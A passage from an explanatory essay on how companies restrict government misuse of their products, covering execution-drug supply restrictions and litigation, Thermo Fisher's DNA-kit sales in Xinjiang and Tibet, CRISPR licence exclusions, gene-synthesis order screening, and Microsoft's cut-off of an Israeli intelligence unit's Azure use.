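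Hospira went further than the Italian campaign group Nessuno tocchi Caino (Hands Off Cain) had asked when it stopped producing sodium thiopental. In *Excellent decision by Hospira to cease production of sodium thiopental* (2011), the group wrote that it would have settled for a medical-use clause in Hospira's contracts and a commitment to keep the Italian product out of prisons. Of the two, the commitment was the difficult one. Hospira's exit also left American hospitals without a domestic supplier.

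### How Lundbeck's programme worked

States soon replaced thiopental with Lundbeck's pentobarbital. Lundbeck objected, but at first it said it could do little. Its Danish headquarters argued that it could not control distribution because an American plant made the drug, and the company dismissed the idea of making distributors sign end-user agreements. It also refused to withdraw the drug, citing a survey of more than 200 American doctors and pharmacists. According to PharmaTimes' *Lundbeck moves to stop use of Nembutal for executions in USA*, 90% of them said that losing the drug would compromise the treatment of some emergency seizures.

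Lundbeck's letters to prisons had no effect, and campaigners put pressure on the company through the press and its investors. Three months after dismissing the agreements, its chief executive, Ulf Wiinberg, met Reprieve, a human rights group in London. A Lundbeck representative said Reprieve had "highlighted the possibilities" for restricting distribution while still supplying hospitals, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lundbeck U-turn in execution drug row*. In June, Wiinberg announced that Lundbeck would impose end-user clauses after all and switch to specialist wholesalers, according to Death Penalty Information Center's *Sole Producer of U.S. Execution Drug Moves to Block Use* (2011).

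Drug makers already used the method he chose, drop-shipping, for about 9% of their products, mostly medicines that were expensive, hard to make or little used, according to the Associated Press' *States* (2011). Lundbeck's claim that it had no control was therefore true only of the ordinary wholesale system, which it was free to leave.

Under the new programme, hospitals ordered Nembutal, Lundbeck's brand of pentobarbital, from Lundbeck instead of a wholesaler. Each order was reviewed before it shipped, the same stage at which companies that make DNA to order do their screening. Olsen and Bluestein, in *Danes restrict US use of death penalty drug*, reported that Lundbeck would review the orders, while according to the Associated Press article on costs, the distributor, Cardinal Health, did so. Orders from prisons in states then carrying out executions were refused. Other buyers had to sign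 the form promising not to resell the drug, and would lose access to it if they broke that promise. A specialty pharmacy division of Cardinal shipped the approved orders.

This avoided two of NSO's problems. The promises came mostly from hospitals, not from the states Lundbeck was trying to restrain, and a hospital has little reason to risk its supply of a seizure drug by selling some to a prison. Lundbeck also didn't need to find out how prisons used the drug, because it refused to supply them.

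But Lundbeck couldn't get back the pentobarbital it had already sold. In July 2011 Ohio had enough for seven executions and Texas had enough for eight, and the drug had a shelf life of about two years. At the end of that year Lundbeck sold Nembutal, its brand of pentobarbital, to Akorn, which agreed to keep the restrictions. In October 2013 Ohio announced that it didn't have enough left for its next execution, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Drug Company Tried to Block the Use of Pentobarbital in Executions*. The last of the old stock would have expired at about that time, so the programme seems to have worked as Lundbeck intended, but with a two-year delay.

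### The rest of the industry follows

European governments helped keep these drugs out of executions. Germany's health minister asked German companies not to supply thiopental for executions, Chemistry World reported. In December 2011 the EU put thiopental, pentobarbital and related drugs under export control. Companies could still get a licence to export the drugs for medical use, although DW calls the measure a ban.

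Pfizer acquired several potential execution drugs when it bought Hospira in 2015. In May 2016 it restricted seven products, among them the sedative midazolam, the paralytic vecuronium bromide and potassium chloride, which stops the heart (GBH's *Pfizer to stop selling drugs for use in lethal injections* (2016)). It would sell them only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, who had to agree not to resell them to prisons "for use in lethal injections", according to Healthcare Packaging. *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016) reported that all 25 federally approved makers of potential execution drugs had now said they opposed this use.

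Pfizer barred the use of its drugs in executions, rather than barring a type of buyer as Lundbeck had. It had good reason to let prisons keep buying, since prison infirmaries also use ordinary hospital drugs. But the policy required distributors to know why a prison wanted a drug.

Refusing to supply executions cost the companies almost nothing. Texas spent $1,224 on thiopental for all 17 of its executions in 2010. Selling to prisons could even hurt a company's other sales by leading people to associate its life-saving drugs with death. Robert Dunham, who then ran the Death Penalty Information Center, called that association "bad for business" in Prison Legal News' *Pfizer Deals Blow to Lethal Injections*.

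### McKesson and Alvogen go to court

Two months after Pfizer announced its policy, the Arkansas prison department bought Pfizer-made vecuronium bromide from the distributor McKesson. McKesson later said that the department had ordered it on an account opened under a doctor's medical licence, which implied a medical purpose. When McKesson learned that the drug was for executions, it asked for the drug back and refunded the price, but Arkansas kept the drug.

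Arkansas planned to execute eight men in 11 days in April 2017, before its midazolam expired. McKesson sued to recover the vecuronium it had sold the state, arguing that Arkansas had obtained it by deception. A prison official testified that he hadn't kept his text messages with the McKesson salesman, but the salesman had, and the messages didn't mention executions.

Judge Wendell Griffen blocked the use of the drug on 14 April. He joined a protest against the death penalty the same day, and the state supreme court threw out his order and took him off death penalty cases. McKesson tried again before Judge Alice Gray, who also blocked its use on 19 April. The supreme court suspended her order the next day, and Arkansas executed Ledell Lee that night. It executed three more men within a week. The other four avoided execution that month for reasons unrelated to McKesson's suit.

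Alvogen had more success. It made the midazolam that Nevada planned to use in July 2018 to execute Scott Dozier, who had given up his appeals and wanted to die. Alvogen argued that the state had no right to keep the drug because Nevada had bought it through Cardinal Health knowing that Alvogen forbade its use in executions. The company said Nevada had sent the drug to an office in Las Vegas instead of the prison to hide its purpose. Alvogen also argued that the execution would damage its reputation.

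Hours before Dozier was due to be executed, Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez stopped Nevada from using Alvogen's midazolam. In September she extended the ban for the rest of the case because she thought Alvogen was likely to win. The makers of the other two drugs in Nevada's protocol joined the suit. Dozier killed himself in January 2019. Under a settlement reported in 2020, Nevada agreed to return the drugs for a refund.

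Both companies accused a state of deceiving them, and the courts never finally decided either case. Alvogen probably had the easier argument, because it had warned states in writing before the dispute, while a McKesson salesman had taken the order. The temporary court orders mattered most, because a state whose drugs are about to expire can lose its chance to use them while it waits for a judgment.

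### How the states found other supplies

The states first turned to foreign sellers. Fierce Pharma reported that Arizona got thiopental from a foreign supplier and Nebraska found a source in India. One British wholesaler sold thiopental to American prisons from the back of a London driving school. In March 2011 federal drug agents seized Georgia's imported supply, and in 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to keep unapproved thiopental out of the country. In 2019 the Justice Department sided with the states, advising that the FDA had no authority over drugs meant for executions.

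Compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, proved a more lasting source. Their products don't go through the FDA approval that manufacturers' drugs do, and they don't keep well. Factory-made pentobarbital can last up to three years, but execution suppliers guarantee theirs for only 45 days, and only if frozen, according to The Medicine & Justice Project, an advocacy newsletter. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Governor says Indiana will not purchase more lethal injection drugs* reported that Governor Mike Braun put the shelf life at 90 days and the price at $300,000 a dose. Ohio had paid $2,158 for a dose in 2011, already ten times what thiopental had cost.

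Compounding pharmacies are sensitive to bad publicity. In early 2014, lawyers for Michael Taylor, a Missouri prisoner, sued the Apothecary Shoppe, an Oklahoma pharmacy, to stop it from supplying the drug for his execution. The pharmacy agreed not to supply it, but Missouri found another pharmacy, refused to name it, and executed Taylor on schedule.

Many states have since written that kind of secrecy into law. Indiana bars anyone from disclosing "the supplier's identity through discovery or as evidence" in any court case, and exempts suppliers from oversight by the pharmacy and medical licensing boards, according to Indiana Public Media's *New records show additional Indiana dollars paid* (2026). States argue that suppliers need protection from threats and boycotts. But these laws also prevent prisoners' lawyers from tracing a drug back through the supply chain, and prevent manufacturers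 from doing so to check whether a hospital or wholesaler broke its promise.

South Carolina's experience suggests that secrecy helps states obtain execution drugs. The state had executed nobody since 2011, and its prison department had made more than 1,300 contacts in search of a drug. It passed a secrecy law in May 2023 and had pentobarbital by September.

Secrecy also makes it hard to check what the drugs contain. Indiana Public Media (2025) reported that Michaela Almgren, a pharmacy professor and expert on compounding, had raised concerns in a sworn statement about the quality, safety and source of Indiana's pentobarbital. Indiana executed Jeffrey Weisheit in November 2026, although his lawyers and some state lawmakers had asked for a pause because of concerns about the supplier, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Jeffrey Weisheit Executed Despite Urging of Attorneys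 and State Lawmakers* (2026).

Some states changed drugs. Ohio turned to midazolam and hydromorphone, a combination no state had used before. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution List 2016* shows that in the year of Pfizer's policy, Florida and Alabama were using midazolam, while Texas and Georgia still had pentobarbital. Lundbeck had kept its own pentobarbital away from prisons, but it couldn't stop others from making the drug.

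Other states switched to nitrogen gas, which suffocates the prisoner by depriving them of oxygen. Alabama carried out the first nitrogen execution in January 2024, and Louisiana followed in 2025. Three large gas companies, Airgas, Air Products and Matheson, have refused to supply nitrogen for executions. Their refusal is harder to enforce than Lundbeck's because nitrogen makes up most of the air, and factories and laboratories everywhere buy it. A court ruling had more effect than the companies' refusal. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Alabama's nitrogen procedure was unconstitutional and barred the state from using it on Jeffery Lee. The state executed him by injection that September.

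A firing squad doesn't depend on a drug company or gas supplier. Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Idaho made it the main execution method in July 2026, after building an execution chamber for almost $1 million. Indiana Courts' *Execution methods* (2026) describes a bill that would have let the prison commissioner choose a firing squad or nitrogen because of "availability considerations". The Indiana House narrowly rejected a firing squad bill that session.

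### What happened to the number of executions

The yearly totals up to 2015 come from the Associated Press' *US death penalty and execution drugs* (2016).

| Year | Executions | By injection | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 51 | 1 electric chair |
| 2010 | 46 | 44 | 1 electric chair, 1 firing squad |
| 2011 | 43 | 43 | None |
| 2012 | 43 | 43 | None |
| 2013 | 39 | 38 | 1 electric chair |
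| 2014 | 35 | 35 | None |
| 2015 | 28 | 28 | None |
| 2016 | 20 | 20 | None |
| 2017 | 23 | 23 | None |
| 2018 | 25 | 23 | 2 electric chair |
| 2019 | 22 | 20 | 2 electric chair |
| 2020 | 17 | 16 | 1 electric chair |
| 2021 | 11 | 11 | None |
| 2022 | 18 | 18 | None |
| 2023 | 24 | 24 | None |
| 2024 | 25 | 22 | 3 nitrogen |
| 2025 | 47 | 39 | 5 nitrogen, 3 firing squad |
| 2026, to 5 December | 41 | 40 | 1 firing squad |

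Executions had already fallen by more than half between their peak of 98 in 1999 and 2010, so the drug makers can't simply be credited with the decline that followed. Juries were also sending fewer people to death row before any of the restrictions, with new death sentences falling from 315 in 1996 to 112 in 2010, according to Death Penalty Information Center's *Entries tagged with "Year End Report"*. The number of executions hardly changed in the first two years after Hospira's exit, while states used up their stocks and found new supplies.

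Several causes contributed to the fall in US executions in 2016. The Spokesman-Review's *Executions in the United States just fell to a 25-year low* (2016) mentions drug shortages and court challenges, including one that left Florida's death penalty in doubt for much of the year. Texas still had pentobarbital but executed only seven people, a 20-year low, according to the Pew Research Center (2016). The pandemic held down the number of executions in 2020 and 2021.

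The effect of the restrictions is much clearer in particular states. Indiana executed nobody between 2009 and December 2024, and in 2024 its governor said that getting pentobarbital had taken "years of effort" (ABC News' *Indiana seeks first execution since 2009 after acquiring lethal injection drug*). According to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*, Louisiana went 15 years without an execution because it couldn't get the drugs. It then turned to nitrogen. Ohio executed eight people in 2010 but has executed nobody since July 2018. Governor Mike DeWine has repeatedly postponed executions. In 2019 he worried that if Ohio used a company's drug in an execution, the company might stop selling the state any of its medicines, including those for patients in state care. No company is known to have done this, but it would be far more serious for a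 state than losing one sedative.

The later rise was mostly political. Florida carried out one execution in 2024 and 19 in 2025, accounting for 18 of the 22 added nationally. It has carried out 21 of the 41 so far in 2026. Governor Ron DeSantis sets the dates there and doesn't have to explain his choices. Public support for the death penalty was falling during this period. *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) reports an autumn 2026 Gallup poll in which 49% of Americans supported it, the lowest share since 1971. Florida still needed drugs for these executions, so supply limits had evidently stopped being much of an obstacle there.

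Together, the restrictions probably explain a modest part of the national fall in executions and much of the long pauses in a few states. They did more to delay executions than to end them. Since the start of 2024, 101 of 113 executions have been by lethal injection, so most states that kept executing people found another supplier instead of changing methods.

### Did the restrictions make executions crueller?

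In 2015 Justice Samuel Alito called efforts to cut off execution drugs a "guerrilla war against the death penalty". Critics of the restrictions argue that states would have kept using reliable sedatives if companies had let them, and that prisoners suffered because companies refused. There is good evidence for this. In January 2014 Dennis McGuire gasped for much of the 25 minutes it took Ohio to kill him with a new two-drug combination. That July Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die in Arizona from the same drugs. Witnesses saw signs of pain and distress in every Alabama nitrogen execution, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Anthony Boyd, whom Alabama planned to kill this way, asked for a firing squad instead. The Supreme Court turned him down, which Justice Sonia Sotomayor said denied him "the barest form of mercy" (Davis Vanguard's *Surge in Death Penalty Cases Results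 in 47 Executions Across 11 States* (2026)).

The usual reply to the charge that drug makers are to blame is that states chose these methods and could have stopped executing people, as Ohio has in practice. That is a good reply, but it doesn't help a prisoner whose state continues executions. A drug shortage also doesn't explain every new method. *Army executes Nidal Hasan by firing squad* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the army shot Hasan on 5 December 2026 because Hegseth had recommended a firing squad, although the Justice Department had called in April for federal executions to resume with pentobarbital.

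The preferred drug, pentobarbital, wasn't reliably humane either, and a better supplier would not have solved that problem. In June 2011, before Lundbeck's restrictions, Roy Blankenship jerked his head and appeared to gasp after Georgia injected him with it. Christa Pike survived two doses in Tennessee in September 2026. Her lawyers say the drug probably pooled in her arms without entering her bloodstream, and the governor halted executions after the attempt (PBS News, *Tennessee governor halts executions after Christa Gail Pike survives lethal injection attempt*, 2026).

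## How do suppliers of DNA technology restrict state users?

Lundbeck could identify a prison by its address, but a police laboratory is harder to judge because the same machine can match a murderer to a crime scene or help catalogue the DNA of a whole minority. Suppliers of DNA technology have refused to sell in particular regions, forbidden certain uses in patent licences, and checked orders individually before shipping them. The order checks are the most promising method, though they seem better suited to stopping terrorists than governments.

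### Thermo Fisher pulls out of Xinjiang

The American company Thermo Fisher Scientific makes machines that read DNA and the kits police use with them to turn a blood sample into a DNA profile. By 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang, in north-western China, were taking blood from people unconnected to any crime and singling out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that officials presented the tests as part of a free health check, and that the journal Nature named Thermo Fisher as a supplier.

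When Human Rights Watch wrote to Thermo Fisher that year, the company replied that "it is not possible" to monitor the use of all its products, but that it expected customers to follow "appropriate regulations" (Wang and Moreau, 2024). A Chinese police force can meet that expectation by obeying the same government that wants the DNA samples.

In February 2019, after the New York Times described its sales in Xinjiang, Thermo Fisher said it would stop selling human identification products there. It attributed the decision to "fact-specific assessments", although Human Rights Watch and members of Congress had been questioning it for more than a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Thermo Fisher’s Necessary, But Insufficient, Step in China* (2019). Later that year the US government blacklisted several Xinjiang police agencies, so American law also restricted sales to them.

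Police in Xinjiang still got the equipment. In June 2021 the New York Times reported that brokers were selling it there. These brokers bundle different makers' products for the police, which can obscure who is responsible for a sale, according to The Intercept's *Tibetan Police Bought Thermo Fisher DNA Equipment, Chinese Government Documents Show* (2022). Thermo Fisher's chief executive told Congress that neither the company nor any authorised distributor had sold to the buyers the newspaper identified (Casper 2023). Both accounts could be true, since a dealer may sell a machine to an innocent buyer elsewhere in China who then resells it. Cellebrite had the same problem with brokers after it left China.

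Lundbeck closed this gap by no longer selling through the ordinary wholesale system. Thermo Fisher has not publicly described doing anything similar. According to the Associated Press's *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, Thermo Fisher ended its sales in Xinjiang in 2021, not 2019.

### The dispute over Tibet

In 2022 The Intercept found that police in Tibet had agreed to buy more than $160,000 worth of Thermo Fisher kits and parts through a Chinese broker. Citizen Lab estimated that the authorities had taken DNA from between 919,000 and 1.2 million people in Tibet since 2016, a quarter to a third of the population. The leaders of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (2022), a US government body that monitors human rights in China, asked Thermo Fisher to investigate. They thought the continuing purchases in Xinjiang strongly suggested that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

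Casper defended the Tibetan sale by writing that the order would cover about 4,000 samples a year, too few to support mass collection, and that he was "confident" the police were doing ordinary casework. Citizen Lab's lower estimate works out at roughly 150,000 samples a year. The order would cover less than 3% of that, so Casper was right that it couldn't have supplied the campaign alone, but he had no way to show whose DNA the police had tested. Free Tibet's *Tibet group response to Thermo Fisher’s flawed reply* compared the company to an arms dealer who is complicit in killings whether he sells all of the guns or 1% of them.

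Other sellers could copy Casper's method, since the size of an order limits how much a customer can misuse the product, even when the seller can't see what the customer is doing. Casper also described the firm that won the Tibetan order as authorised, so Thermo Fisher had a dealer it could tell to stop, unlike in the reported Xinjiang sales.

A year later the company told Axios that it had decided in mid-2023 to end these sales "based on a number of factors", which it did not name (*Thermo Fisher halts DNA collection kit sales in Tibet*, 2024). Investor pressure may have been one of them. Silver's *Thermo Fisher halts forensic tech sales in Tibet* reported that Azzad Asset Management withdrew a shareholder proposal on human rights after the company promised to stop the sales on 31 December 2023. Thermo Fisher said it would use controls like those for Xinjiang, which the commission had found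 inadequate. It is unclear whether Tibetan police have bought more of its kits since then.

A regional ban can also miss many of the people it is meant to protect. Thermo Fisher stopped selling in the Tibet Autonomous Region, but many Tibetans live in neighbouring provinces. In Qinghai, one of those provinces, a police department posted a photo of boys having their fingers pricked while officers stood by.

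Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch and Yves Moreau, a bioinformatician, argue that DNA surveillance is a national project in China, where police databases may hold more than 140 million profiles. They want the company to stop selling DNA products to police, courts and forensic laboratories throughout China until independent auditors can monitor its customers. Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted an immediate nationwide halt, according to Fortune's *A US biotech company has halted sales of DNA kits in Tibet* (2024). A national ban would be easier to enforce because buyers could no longer evade it by moving kits between provinces. It would also take a useful tool away from detectives investigating rapes and murders.

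Thermo Fisher stopped selling in the regions of China where most Uyghurs and many Tibetans live, but it has kept selling elsewhere in the country and promoted its kits at a police trade show there in 2025. Kang (2025) reported in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* that the company's website described the kits as designed for the Chinese population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans", until reporters contacted it in August 2025. The company said that the kits cannot distinguish between specific ethnic groups. Even so, the description is hard to reconcile with its decision to stop selling in those regions.

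US law adds few restrictions of its own. Kang notes that a ban on exporting police equipment to China, adopted after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, doesn't account for newer technology or general-purpose products that police can use. The heads of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China have asked the Commerce Department to control exports of technology used to collect biometric data.

Chinese police would probably have alternatives if Thermo Fisher left. Japan's Hitachi advertised DNA sequencers to them in 2021, and China has large genomics companies. AFP's *US bans imports from Chinese genomics companies over forced labour concerns* (2026) reports that the United States banned imports from three of these companies in October 2026 over claims that they had collected genetic material used to track persecuted people. The ban doesn't prove that the police switched from Thermo Fisher's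 products to those of the three companies.

### The Broad Institute's forbidden edits

The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, holds important patents on CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen point. In 2016 it licensed CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto for farming but prohibited three uses. Monsanto was not allowed to make gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population by passing to nearly all offspring. It also was not allowed to make sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new ones every year, or to use the tool on tobacco for smoking.

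A patent owner can sue anyone who uses the invention without permission. If Monsanto had built a gene drive, it would have infringed the Broad Institute's patent as well as broken its contract. The Broad could also sue a company that had never signed a contract, whereas NSO could enforce its contract terms only against those who had signed them.

But a patent applies only in the countries that granted it, and it expires after about 20 years. The inventor also has to publish how the invention works, which helps a laboratory that ignores the patent to copy the invention. To enforce the patent, the Broad would have to find out what the laboratory was doing, and it has no special access to closed government facilities.

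The US government has a further advantage because the National Institutes of Health helped pay for the Broad's CRISPR research. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university or research institute can own what it invents with federal money, but the government gets a free, irrevocable licence to use the invention anywhere in the world, or to have contractors use it on its behalf. The Broad can't attach its list of forbidden uses to this licence, because the licence comes from the funding agreement.

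If the US army wanted a gene drive to wipe out a species of mosquito, it could use the federally funded CRISPR inventions without asking the Broad or paying for them. Such a project is plausible, since in 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced $65 million for a programme on controlling gene editing that included work on gene drives.

These rights don't cover inventions made entirely with private money, although a separate law lets the government use any patent if it pays compensation. They also don't require the Broad to hand over materials or send scientists to help. The Bayh-Dole Act also lets an agency require a patent owner to license other companies in some circumstances, such as to meet a health need, but no agency used that power in the law's first 40 years.

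The Broad seems to have written its exclusions with companies in mind. Nobody has reported that they stopped a government from doing anything.

### Checking every order of DNA

Gene-synthesis companies make and ship DNA to match sequences that scientists send them. Some sequences come from dangerous pathogens or toxins, so suppliers have good reason to review an order before filling it.

In 2009 large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a shared protocol. Members compare each ordered gene with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and check the customer's identity. If the sequence is worrying, staff look more closely at whether the customer works for a real institution and has a legitimate need for it. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or alert the authorities.

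A gene-synthesis company examines an order while it can still refuse it, whereas NSO mostly waits for complaints. The company also learns more from an order than Planet Labs does, because a DNA sequence gives some idea of what the product could do. But it can't tell what the customer intends from the sequence alone, because vaccine researchers may need the same piece of a virus as someone planning an attack.

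American screening policy began as voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House science office (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), under which scientists with federal research money would have to buy from suppliers that screened. A presidential order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

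Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that will require recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the suppliers and their screening software, whereas the old framework relied largely on companies vouching for themselves.

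The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Even after it is sold, such a machine must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline.

Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one scientist's violation can count against a whole university. The US government is using its money to make DNA sellers stricter, whereas it used its contracts with Anthropic to demand looser terms.

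### A shared standard against substitution

A supplier that screens customers when its competitors don't may just send suspicious ones to a competitor, and it bears a cost that the competitor avoids. A shared standard reduces both problems because the next supplier asks the same questions, though it may decide differently. None of the surveillance companies had such a standard, and neither did Anthropic when OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal.

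The standard works only if enough suppliers follow it. The consortium has long said that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. But Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, which implies that fewer do so now. The two figures are compatible if many small companies don't screen. The three also want to keep it unclear which suppliers might fill a dangerous order. That makes sense as a defence, but it prevents the public from checking which companies keep their promises.

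The new American policy doesn't bind suppliers that sell only to private customers, but major US synthesis companies have endorsed a law that would cover the whole American market. Their support is unusual among the sellers in these disputes, and it suits the companies' interests, since rivals that don't screen would have to pay for it too. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, 2026). Two bipartisan bills were pending in mid-November.

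American screening rules could spread abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to the American market. Britain, the EU and New Zealand have their own screening efforts.

### When the customer is a government laboratory

Customer checks tend to favour governments. A military laboratory has a real address, trained staff and often a believable reason to study a pathogen, such as developing a vaccine. The supplier duties that the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes are the same whether the customer is a university or an army.

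Governments impose a stricter test on some state laboratories. In December 2021 the United States put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences on its trade blacklist. A US synthesis company that refuses the academy's orders is obeying its government, regardless of what the industry's protocol recommends.

Reporting suspicious orders does little to restrict the supplier's own government. Under the new policy, suppliers report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier that flagged an order from an American military laboratory would be reporting one part of the government to another. A foreign state could avoid being reported by making the DNA itself, on machines from a manufacturer outside the American rules.

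No gene-synthesis company has publicly named a government laboratory that it refused under the shared protocol. Companies may have refused some without announcing it, since suppliers have little reason to embarrass a customer or reveal what made them suspicious. Thermo Fisher did publicly refuse state customers. The better documented of its two bans covered Xinjiang, where police were still obtaining its equipment two years later.

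## How did cloud companies enforce their terms against military and police customers?

Cloud companies rent out storage and computing power in their own data centres. Unlike Thermo Fisher, whose machines end up in the customer's laboratory, they keep the hardware and can stop a customer from using it at any time. They also hold the customer's files but usually promise not to read them. In 2025 Microsoft kept that promise and still found enough evidence to cut off part of its service to an Israeli intelligence unit, but only after journalists told it where to look.

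### The calls on Azure

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Unit 8200 is roughly equivalent to the American NSA. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, while Azure let it keep the calls of millions of people. Several sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

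By July 2025 the Israeli military stored about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough for some 200 million hours of recorded calls. Outsiders could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

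Microsoft and the journalists' sources disagree about what the company knew. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and engineers from both sides then built a separate area of Azure for the unit. Microsoft said that Nadella attended for ten minutes, that the work concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians. But an intelligence source said managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, because the unit told them it had run out of space for audio files. Microsoft had little reason to ask what the unit was storing, because it expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

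### Why the first review found nothing

Microsoft had already investigated once, after employee complaints and earlier press reports. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and studied documents. They found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken the company's terms of service.

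Microsoft admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own computers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on other suppliers' cloud services. Neither gap explains why the review missed the calls, which were reportedly on Microsoft's own servers. The reviewers more likely missed them because they were looking for signs that the military had used Azure to target or hurt people, and an archive of phone calls is not an obvious sign of that. In May Microsoft summarised its terms as forbidding harm and unlawful effects on people, without mentioning mass surveillance. In August it said its standard terms also forbade mass surveillance.

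The first review also depended on what employees were willing to say. Microsoft later decided to give staff in some countries clearer guidance on their security clearances. Some employees in Israel may have believed that their clearances prevented them from telling headquarters what they knew, though Microsoft has not said so.

### Finding a breach without reading the files

On 15 August Microsoft announced that the law firm Covington & Burling would check the Guardian's claims with help from a technical consultancy. The investigators used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, and did not open the ministry's files. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The evidence included information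 about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

A cloud company charges by use, so it has to record how much storage each account takes up, where the storage is and which services the account runs. These records can't show that a file is a phone call, and an archive of drone video might produce a similar bill. The journalists reported which unit kept the data, in which country and for what purpose, and Microsoft could check the unit and country against its records. Internal messages could also show what Microsoft's engineers thought they were building. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access".

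The records also cast doubt on the Israeli military's statement, made after the Guardian's report, that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data.

Microsoft disabled the services and gave the ministry an opportunity to show that it had used them within the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Microsoft never said it had proved mass surveillance. NSO has to ask a suspected customer for its logs, but Microsoft already held the billing records and could act on a strong suspicion. A company that acts on strong suspicion doesn't need to read customers' files, but it will sometimes cut off a customer that has done nothing wrong.

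### What the cut-off achieved

Microsoft cut off only Unit 8200's use of certain Azure services, and the Israeli military remained a client, according to The Daily Star's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's use of spy tech*. The defence ministry still buys software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation from Microsoft. An Israeli official said the cut-off had not harmed the military's capabilities.

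The unit had probably moved its recordings by the time Microsoft cut off access, seven weeks after the first article. The publicity led Microsoft to investigate, but it also gave the unit reason to expect that it might soon lose access. Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers* cites the Guardian's report that the unit quickly moved its archive off the Dutch servers after the first article, reportedly to Amazon. Microsoft is more cautious, writing that the ministry "apparently planned" to move the data to a competitor.

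A cut-off can also interfere with uses that few people would object to. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that Microsoft's restrictions were complicating the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. He had asked the court to stop the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors wanted to use against him.

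Microsoft concluded its inquiry in June 2026, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Besides the guidance on clearances, Microsoft promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts and periodic reviews of how its policies apply when circumstances change. It also promised employees better training and set up a channel for anonymously reporting suspected misuse of its technology.

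None of these changes lets Microsoft see more of what a customer stores. The most useful may be a plan to reconsider what should trigger extra checks, because Microsoft can see without journalists' help that an intelligence agency's storage abroad is growing fast.

The head of Microsoft's Israeli business left in May 2026. In *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026), EFF took the departure as a sign that someone who broke the company's human rights commitments could lose their job, but complained that outsiders had to infer the connection. In *Microsoft come clean about your ties to the Israeli military*, Access Now objected that the company had not said which services it suspended or which remained active. The June summary doesn't identify the suspended services either.

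### A contract that rules out enforcement

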